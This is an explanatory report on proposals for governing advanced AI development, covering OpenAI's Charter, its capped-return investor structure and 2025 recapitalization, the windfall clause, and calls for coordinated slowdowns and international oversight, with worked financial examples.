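# Governing advanced AI development: capped returns, coordinated limits and international oversight

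## What has been proposed, by whom and why

Governance of advanced AI development means the rules, contracts and institutions that determine who may build very powerful AI, how fast, and who profits from it. Since 2018, AI companies, researchers and governments have proposed three main approaches. A capped return is a contractual limit on what investors can receive from an AI company, stated as a multiple of their investment. Coordinated limits are agreements among rival companies or states on how fast AI may advance. International oversight would put the most powerful projects under an agency that can inspect them wherever they are. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed versions of all three between 2018 and 2023, and later proposals from inside and outside the industry share much of their content.

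### What frontier developers do

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which grew out of Elon Musk's company xAI. Training means adjusting a model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit a vast body of data, then refining its behavior with practice and feedback. In Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the human work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and monitor the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

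Advanced AI development depends on computing power, or "compute". Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Models that use more compute, power and data have consistently performed better, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so developers keep buying more. The training compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, roughly ten-thousandfold in all, as developers ran more chips in parallel, trained for longer and bought better chips. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

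The training run that produces a released model uses only part of an AI company's computing power. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and training and serving around a billion users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Outsiders can watch for computing on this scale because the largest data centers draw close to a gigawatt of power and take about two years to build.

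### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Developers usually say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence refers to more advanced AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Recursive self-improvement is one route from AGI to superintelligence. AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. If people dropped out of the loop, the pace of progress would depend on how much compute the systems had and how efficiently they used it. Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic in June 2026, said that "we are not there yet", but that the full loop could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company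 merged in May. On a recurring test, in which a model rewrites a small training program to make it run faster, Anthropic's models went from about a threefold speedup in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People still chose the goals. Favaro and Clark said the trend could stall if research judgment does not come from scaling or if chips and electricity run short, but they thought this unlikely.

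The term "recursive self-improvement" has since been used more loosely. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was already "starting to happen" across the industry, meaning that AI was playing a growing part in building the next generation of AI. Proposals that mention recursive self-improvement do not always make clear whether they mean a partial loop that people steer or a closed loop that runs without them.

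### Why no developer wants to slow down alone

All three kinds of proposal address the same problem. Powerful AI may be dangerous if developers build it faster than they learn to control it, and some of the people building it think that point is near. In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue what its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Yet a developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

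Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation with a term from game theory. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Pressing on still looks better to each, because it wins the lead if the other slows down and avoids falling behind if the other doesn't. Both therefore press on and end up in the race that neither wanted. The argument assumes that each company prefers leading to a shared slowdown. A company with the opposite preference would gladly slow down if it could be sure the others would too, so its difficulty would be trust. Anthropic described its own position in similar terms. It expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less.

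In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described the same problem, writing that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios reported that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

The potential gains in money and power make the bind worse. When OpenAI announced its cap on investors' returns in March 2019, it expected success to bring "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", Euronews (2026) reported. The same month, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) said he much preferred a future in which people hold power in a decentralized way to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence.

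A cap on returns reduces how much investors gain from winning the race to develop advanced AI. A coordinated limit lets rivals slow down together, but only if each can tell that the others are complying. Checking compliance would be a large part of an oversight body's job.

### The OpenAI Charter (2018)

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2018 it published a Charter on how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The Charter commits OpenAI to four principles: spreading the benefits broadly, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. OpenAI declared that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, and company directors normally owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI expected to need a great deal of money and promised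 to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could hinder broad benefit.

The best-known passage is in the section on long-term safety. OpenAI was worried that the final stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

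The OpenAI Charter promises that, under certain conditions, OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is ahead and start helping it. One company can leave the race this way without anyone else's consent, and the leader has more time to be careful because it gains a helper and loses a pursuer. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and did not say who would estimate the rival's chances of success, who would decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough, or what assistance would consist of. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the ground that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affects society.

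### "Planning for AGI and beyond" (February 2023)

By early 2023 OpenAI had investors whose returns were capped and a very popular product, ChatGPT. In "Planning for AGI and beyond", it wrote that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. It preferred a gradual transition, in which developers release successively stronger systems and society adapts to each while the stakes are still fairly low. It also said it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and that it might change its plans for continuous release if the balance of benefit and harm shifted.

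In describing its own structure, OpenAI pointed to its Charter's promise to assist other projects and to its cap on shareholders' returns. The cap was meant to keep the company from being tempted "to attempt to capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous in the process. OpenAI also said that the nonprofit governing it "can override any for-profit interests". The nonprofit could, for instance, cancel the company's equity obligations to shareholders if safety required it, or pay for a vast experiment in universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The override lets the board act against shareholders once a conflict has arisen, whereas the cap weakens the motive to take risks beforehand.

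The remaining proposals concern what all leading developers should do. OpenAI thought it "important" that efforts like its own submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release or withdraw one from use, and for major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. More tentatively, it said that at some point it "may be important" to have independent review before training begins, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models.

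A limit of that last kind restricts the rate of growth, so models could still get bigger every year. At the recent trend of fivefold a year, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would give way to one of about 1.25 × 10²⁸ two years later. Under an agreement that allowed only a doubling each year, the figure would be 2 × 10²⁷, about a sixth as much. (The doubling is purely an illustration; OpenAI proposed no number.)

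OpenAI wanted this brake because of a possible "takeoff", the period in which AI becomes capable enough to speed up its own progress. It thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that AGI efforts would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". It also thought society might need a slowdown to adapt, even if the technical problems did not require one.

### "Governance of superintelligence" (May 2023)

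Three months later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023). They wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They argued that governments and companies could not wait for harm before acting, because such systems might threaten human survival.

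"Governance of superintelligence", published in May 2023 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, first proposes coordination among the leading developers, in one of two forms. Major governments could set up a single project that many existing efforts would join. Or the developers could agree that the growth of AI capability at the frontier be "limited to a certain rate per year", with a new organization to back the agreement. OpenAI's proposal in February had been to limit growth in compute instead. The difference matters because a developer with a better training method could stay within a compute limit while exceeding a capability limit. The May proposal does not specify a rate or a unit for measuring capability.

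The new organization would be "something like an IAEA", a reference to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system and how they secured it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought that tracking compute and energy use might make the idea workable. They suggested that companies first voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries then put those parts into law. The agency would deal with existential risk, while each country would decide matters such as what an AI may say.

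Their remaining requirement was technical. Someone had to learn how to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open research question.

The three wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits, because the risks of the systems of 2023 seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. They argued that applying the same standards to weaker models would draw attention away from the most powerful ones. For the most powerful systems they wanted strong public oversight, with people around the world deciding democratically on the bounds of AI behavior, but admitted they did not yet know how to design such a mechanism.

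The three gave two reasons for building superintelligence. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they believed it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop. They argued that the upsides are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, the number of builders is growing fast, and it lies on the field's current technological path. Stopping it would therefore take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Most of these points explain why stopping it would be difficult, and the surveillance regime is the closest they came to saying what the risk would be.

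### Proposals from 2018 to December 2026

Groups outside the companies have been more willing to call for a stop. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause on "giant AI experiments". In October 2025 it organized a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, and researchers have since drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into effect.

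Industry proposals came quickly in 2026. Six companies joined President Trump in signing a voluntary accord at the White House, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In November, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but still opposed a pause.

| Date | Who | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI, Charter | Stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that is closer to AGI |
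| March 2019 | OpenAI | Cap the returns of investors and employees; the nonprofit owns the rest |
| February 2023 | OpenAI | Independent audits before release; possible limit on growth in training compute |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, open letter | Pause giant AI experiments |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Yearly limit on capability growth; an IAEA-like agency for superintelligence |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
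| April 2026 | Altman | Work with governments, international agencies and rivals to solve serious problems before proceeding |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Build the means to verify a slowdown or pause; join one if others verifiably do |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Embedded evaluators, then coordination among democracies, then global coordination |
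| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies (NPR) | Voluntary internal and external reviews |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Legislation on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits and pacing |

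## Writing a cap on investors' returns

Whoever writes a cap on returns has to decide whom it covers, how high it is, in what order people get paid, where any excess goes and who can change the terms. The best-documented example is OpenAI LP, the "capped-profit" company that OpenAI's nonprofit created in March 2019 to raise money for computing power and staff. In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compared its equity to a bond, whose issuer owes a fixed amount and "once it's paid out, it's gone", whereas an ordinary company owes its shareholders part of its profits for as long as it exists. Sutskever said OpenAI would become a nonprofit again after it had paid its investors and employees in full.

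### Who is capped, and at what multiple

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a form of company in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the limited partners were investors and employees, whose returns were all capped. Capping employees' returns matters because they build and test the models, while most investors only supply money. Sutskever said that Altman held no equity and that the other founders' equity was capped.

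Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they put in, a multiple that OpenAI called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It expected to offer a lower multiple in later rounds, as the risk fell. It negotiated the cap in advance with each partner, so no single cap applied to the whole company. A multiple of the sum invested can't work for an employee who invests nothing, so a contract with employees needs some other base, such as the value of their shares on the day they receive them. OpenAI's announcement gave no formula.

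A fund run by the startup investor Y Combinator invested $10 million in OpenAI early on, according to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*, which drew on an exhibit from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. With returns capped at 100 times the investment, the fund could receive at most $1 billion. If its share of the profits would otherwise have come to $3 billion, it would keep $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If its share came to $400 million, it would keep all of it. The exhibit lists a "target redemption value" of $2 billion for the University of Michigan, 100 times the $20 million it invested.

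Microsoft invested later, putting in far more money at a lower multiple. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports a target of $92 billion on about $13 billion, or roughly seven times the investment. The five early investors that The Next Web lists put in a total of $133 million, which at 100 times comes to $13.3 billion. Microsoft's claim was about seven times as large as their combined claim. A drafter who looks only at the multiple can miss how much money investors will be entitled to ahead of the nonprofit.

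The contract also has to define what counts as a return. Microsoft's 2023 agreement gave it exclusive rights to commercialize OpenAI's intellectual property, as Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out at the trial. A cap on cash payments does not limit what such rights are worth to the investor unless the contract counts their value toward the cap.

### The order of payment

OpenAI's investors held shares in what Fortune (2023) called a "waterfall", in which profits go to the holders at the top until they have received what the contract allows them, then to the next group. The contracts are private, but two secondhand accounts describe the order of payment. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* puts the earliest investors and employees first, then Microsoft, with the nonprofit taking what remains. 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion*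 (2026) likewise puts Michigan ahead of Microsoft.

Testimony at the trial supplied the amounts. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reported that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay every participant's target. The nonprofit had a target of its own, $6.08 billion, for intellectual property that the agreement valued at $60.8 million. That is again 100 times. The nonprofit thus had a small claim alongside the investors and a right to everything left over at the end, so its share of the total would have depended heavily on how much OpenAI earned:

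| Total paid out | Amount to the nonprofit | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | 2% |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | 46% |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | 73% |

(These sums follow from the 2023 targets and leave out any later increase in them.)

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, objected to the top row. He asked whether Microsoft's contribution was 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. Local News Matters reported that John Coates of Harvard Law School, testifying for OpenAI, disputed Schizer's opinion that the nonprofit had got an unfair deal and said some of his opinions lacked quantitative analysis. Schizer's percentage is correct for the first $275 billion. But OpenAI designed the cap for the case in which AGI earns much more than that, and most of the money would then have gone to the nonprofit.

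Investors could also wait a long time to be paid. OpenAI kept the right to reinvest all its profits until it had built AGI, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* (November 2023). OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened.

### Who controls the company

The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI LP. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI put this in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. That duty included the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival, and OpenAI was willing to merge with one even if investors then got nothing.

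Two rules limited conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Investors had no board seats. The nonprofit therefore had the power to enforce the cap, and it had a reason to because it owned any returns above it.

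It also had the power to help change the cap. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", and its published terms did not make the multiple permanent.

### The reported yearly rise

By late 2023 the terms had reportedly changed. The Economist wrote, without naming a source, that "thanks to a rule change" the cap would rise by 20 percent a year starting in 2025. Better evidence emerged in May 2026, when the court saw a memo that Microsoft's management had sent to its board in January 2023. According to Luciano-Adams, the memo described a $92 billion target that would grow with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had met it. Schizer described the 20 percent increases as applying to investors generally. The memo supports the rise in Microsoft's target, but the evidence that the first investors' 100-fold cap would also rise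 comes only from The Economist's report and Schizer's testimony.

Compounded, an increase of that size soon changes the character of a cap. After *n* yearly increases, a multiple of 100 becomes 100 × 1.2ⁿ:

| Yearly increases | Multiple | Most that a $10 million investor can receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1 billion |
| 4 | 207 | $2.07 billion |
| 10 | 619 | $6.19 billion |
| 20 | 3,834 | $38.3 billion |

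Microsoft's $92 billion cap would pass $190 billion after four increases, before any adjustment for inflation. Once profits are high enough to reach the cap, every dollar added to the cap reduces the nonprofit's share by a dollar.

There is a reasonable argument for raising the cap somewhat over time, because a fixed multiple ignores when investors are paid, and OpenAI could postpone payment indefinitely. Seven times the original investment is a return of about 22 percent a year if it arrives after ten years, but only about 10 percent if it takes twenty. A fixed cap also gives investors a reason to press for early payment, which is awkward for a company that wants to be patient.

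Twenty percent is a high rate, however. Sutskever's comparison with a bond fits a fixed multiple, but a target that grows until the company pays it is closer to a loan at 20 percent interest with no repayment date. If the increase applied to the whole $275 billion, it would add $55 billion in the first year. 24/7 Wall St. reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2026 was around $25 billion, before costs. Under those terms, the obligation would have grown faster than the company could pay it down, unless OpenAI became enormously profitable or settled with investors another way, such as through a public sale of shares. A drafter who wants to compensate investors for waiting could choose a lower rate or stop the increases after a set number of years.

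### The windfall clause

A windfall clause also targets extreme profits, but through donations rather than a cap on returns. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) defined it as an AI firm's commitment to donate a significant part of such profits, made before the firm has any serious prospect of earning them. They wanted the money to benefit humanity broadly and especially to repair harm from the AI that earned it, for instance by retraining people who had lost their jobs.

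The trigger is the firm's profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The authors chose a share because a fixed sum would come to mean less as the economy grew. Their illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket:

| Profit as a share of world output | Portion of profit in this bracket that the firm donates |
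|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues calculated what a firm would owe if it earned $5 trillion in 2060, when they expected world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm would owe nothing on its first $268 billion, which is 0.1 percent of world output. It would owe 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the firm's profit.

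A promise of that size costs little because the firm will probably never have to keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a firm in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits and would then owe the same amount every year forever. Discounting future payments at 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at about $649 million, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Their figure looks low, since the same assumptions give roughly $1 billion, but even that is small for a promise of this size.

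American courts generally defer to managers on corporate gifts and judge a decision by what managers could foresee when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, and the options eventually brought Zuckerberg more than $5.3 billion before tax. The award looks excessive in hindsight but was reasonable at the time.

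The clause and the cap differ most in who gives up money and how much:

| | Capped return | Windfall clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Investors and employees, who forgo returns above their ceiling | The firm, out of its profits, so all shareholders bear the cost |
| When | Once payouts reach a multiple of the sum invested | In any year when profit passes a set share of world output |
| Portion taken above the threshold | All of it | 1% to 50% in the illustrative schedule |
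| Who receives it | The nonprofit that owns the excess | Distributors whom the clause would have to name |
| Who can enforce it | The nonprofit, through its contracts and its control of the company | Whoever the clause gives the right to sue |

The two schemes would redirect very different shares of a $1 trillion profit. Under OpenAI's 2023 targets, about $731 billion of the first $1 trillion paid out would go to the nonprofit. Under the illustrative windfall schedule, a firm that earned $1 trillion in 2060 would owe $7.3 billion, less than 1 percent. It would owe a further payment for each year its profits stayed that high, but the amounts would still be far apart.

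O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately made the clause mild. They wanted signatories always to have a reason to earn more, because a firm without one might look for ways around the clause, and they wanted signatories to stay competitive with firms that had not signed. Because it is mild, a windfall clause is mainly a way to share the proceeds and does little to weaken the motive to race.

Taxation could also share these profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that it might be better overall. They argued that a firm can adopt the clause without waiting for a political majority, and that the money can cross borders, which most tax revenue does not. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle course, citing concern that taxes may be insufficient if a few AI labs make monopoly profits. Evasion is a harder problem. A firm could use accounting to shift its profits or refuse to pay,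 and O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that careful drafting would only partly solve this.

### Would a cap make developers more careful?

OpenAI meant its cap to weaken the motive to take reckless risks. An example with invented numbers shows when it would. Suppose an investor has put in $10 million, and the company can either test its next model thoroughly or rush it out. Testing will certainly bring the investor $500 million. Rushing has a 30 percent chance of bringing $3 billion and otherwise brings nothing.

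Without a cap, rushing is worth $900 million on average, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers it. A cap of 100 times the investment cuts the prize to $1 billion and the average to $300 million, which makes testing the better choice. A cap of 300 times changes nothing, because the prize is no larger than the cap. Rushing becomes the better choice once the cap exceeds about 167 times. A cap that starts at 100 times and rises by 20 percent a year reaches 144 after two increases and passes that threshold with the third, at 173.

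The example assumes that the investor can influence the decision. OpenAI's investors had no board seats, though they could refuse to put in more money. A cap on financial returns also doesn't restrain anyone who wants AGI for the power it brings. A cap has no effect while returns are below it, so two companies whose investors are far from their limits will race as hard as they would without caps.

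Critics raised this problem in 2019, when TechCrunch reported concern that OpenAI might end up no different from other AI startups because a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied. Musk made the same complaint in court in 2026, testifying that if the cap is "super high", then OpenAI is "really a for-profit ..." (Fortune, 2026).

One way to judge a cap is by how valuable the company must become before investors reach it. According to Fortune (2026), Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm paid $50 million for 5 percent of OpenAI, which implies a value of about $1 billion for the whole company. A cap of 100 times the investment would start to bind when OpenAI was worth around $100 billion, or more once later investors had diluted the firm's stake. That was a remote prospect for a laboratory with about 100 employees and no commercial product. Khosla wrote to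 his own investors to apologize for how "foolhardy" the deal looked. Seven years later, OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion.

It is less clear how close the first investors came to their ceiling. The Next Web values Michigan's stake at the full 100 times the original investment, while Parameter puts Khosla's at about 30 times. Either way, a ceiling that looked symbolic in 2019 had become relevant by 2026. The best reply to the critics is that a cap too high to affect ordinary success can still matter in the extreme case it was meant for.

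### Raising money under a cap

A cap low enough to matter may drive investors away, and OpenAI's experience gives this objection some support. Muppidi wrote in *Who Will Own the New OpenAI, in One Chart* that OpenAI's caps would have kept newer investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank from large gains unless it restructured. NBC Philadelphia reported that OpenAI had to become a full for-profit by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round. In October 2025, it replaced the capped interests with conventional equity, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

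Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits also put investors off. Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits* that some investors hoped Microsoft would give up part of its claim, because that claim lowered the value of newer investors' shares. Microsoft could veto any change to it. A new investor in a waterfall has to consider both its own ceiling and the claims ahead of it, and the evidence from OpenAI does not show how much each deterred investors. OpenAI still raised $13 billion from Microsoft on capped terms. When Molo remarked at the trial that a $92 billion target was "not bad", Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the result could also have been zero or negative. Investors will apparently accept a cap when it is high relative to the risk, but they become harder to persuade as the company grows more valuable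 and needs much larger sums.

Competition makes this worse, because an investor who thinks two developers equally promising will choose the one that doesn't cap returns. The capped company then has less money for computing power, and the lead may pass to a company without a cap. Sutskever said in 2023 that he knew of no other company with OpenAI's structure, so OpenAI faced this disadvantage alone.

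A capped company can look for investors who care about more than the return. OpenAI called its first backers "mission-aligned", and of the $133 million that The Next Web lists, $70 million came from a charitable foundation and a university. But such investors could hardly have supplied the $40 billion that OpenAI sought in 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed asking for almost nothing until profits are enormous, which protects the signatory but weakens the restraint. If every frontier developer adopted a cap, or a law imposed one on all of them, none could attract investors by offering uncapped returns. Investors could still move their money to other industries, so even a universal cap would have to be high enough for developers to raise the money for their data centers.

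## Keeping a cap in force, and how OpenAI's ended

OpenAI's cap on returns lasted from March 2019 to October 2025. It ended when the nonprofit that had created it agreed to exchange it for ordinary shares; no court struck it down. The two state officials best placed to challenge the exchange negotiated conditions instead.

### The announcement of May 2025

OpenAI first planned a bigger change that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change course. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company beneath it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors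 must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests.

Altman addressed the cap in one sentence of his accompanying letter to employees. He wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but didn't in a world with many such companies, so everyone would now hold ordinary stock. Elsewhere in the letter, he put the cost of making AI broadly available at hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. Altman also said the new structure would be easier to understand and more capital would make acquisitions easier, Fortune (2025) reported. The old structure was complicated, as Levine (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*.

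Altman did not explain why the number of developers matters. One argument is that developers compete for capital. Investors have to accept a lone developer's terms but can leave a capped developer for an uncapped rival, which is equally a reason to cap every developer at once. Perhaps Altman meant instead that a lone developer of AGI might capture a huge part of the world's wealth, which a cap would pass on to the public, whereas competing developers would hold each other's profits down. That is a weaker argument for removing caps, because if competition kept profits down, investors would seldom reach their caps and would gain little from removing them.

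Critics thought investors gained the most. Parmy Olson, in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished, noted that OpenAI's $300 billion valuation might already have put some early backers close to their 100-fold limit. Venture capitalists hope for more than that from their best investments, and one firm's early stake in Snap had returned 250 times its cost. Olson expected investors to push OpenAI to release systems faster and with less caution, though without board seats their only leverage was their money.

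### The recapitalization of October 2025

OpenAI completed the exchange on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, the company became OpenAI Group PBC, and all the owners received the same type of stock. OpenAI gave the stakes at closing, which imply a value of about $500 billion for the whole company:

| Holder | Stake | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
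| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, equivalent to growth of about 17 percent a year. The further the price is above that mark, the more shares the foundation gets.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the cap, it might have waited decades for most of its money. The nonprofit would begin by committing $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks.

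Besides exchanging its capped claim, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune reported. Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, through 2032, and an independent panel will verify whether OpenAI has built AGI.

### What the attorneys general required

A charity's beneficiaries usually cannot supervise it themselves, so American states give the job to their attorneys general. In OpenAI's case, Jennings represented "all of humanity". She hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal and said she wanted the nonprofit to keep control, put safety first and get fair financial treatment. Bonta supervised OpenAI's charitable assets in California. Neither asked a court to block the exchange, but both obtained conditions.

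The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. While the foundation holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove directors. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI lists six kinds of action for which the company needs the foundation's written consent. They include changing the company's mission, selling its material assets and issuing most kinds of shares that carry a vote for directors.

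On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not join the board.

OpenAI must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or mission, or to a material weakening of the Class N shares. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the foundation's expense. The company must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

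Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since nothing showed that it had ever made the business follow its values. The nonprofit's board did fire Altman in 2023, but he was back within days, and two of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. That history supports Weissman's doubt about whether the board can use its powers against the company's management, as does the overlap between the two boards. Every foundation director except Kolter initially sat on both, though the conditions required one more to leave the company's board within a year.

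The conditions protect the foundation's control better than its financial stake. None of the six consent rights covers the foundation's percentage stake in the company, which falls whenever OpenAI issues new shares and the foundation doesn't buy a proportional share of them. The foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, which would end the foundation's control.

The cap was supposed to reduce what investors could gain from recklessness. The conditions don't reduce that gain, so they rely on directors to resist the incentive it creates.

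### When the nonprofit loses by the exchange

The foundation gave up a claim to everything above the investors' caps and received a fixed share of the whole. Which is worth more depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Let *V* be the total that the company ever distributes to its owners, and *K* the most that all the capped investors together can receive. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets *V* − *K*, or nothing if *V* is smaller than *K*. Under the new structure it gets 0.26*V*. The two are equal when

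*V* − *K* = 0.26*V*, so 0.74*V* = *K*, and *V* ≈ 1.35*K*.

If OpenAI pays out more than about 1.35 times the investors' combined caps, the nonprofit would have done better with the cap.

The 2023 targets disclosed at the Musk trial allow a rough estimate. They came to $275 billion, including about $6 billion for the nonprofit itself, so *K* was about $269 billion and the break-even point about $363 billion:

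| Total paid out | Nonprofit's amount under the cap | Nonprofit's amount with 26% of the equity |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $6 billion at most | $52 billion |
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $130 billion |
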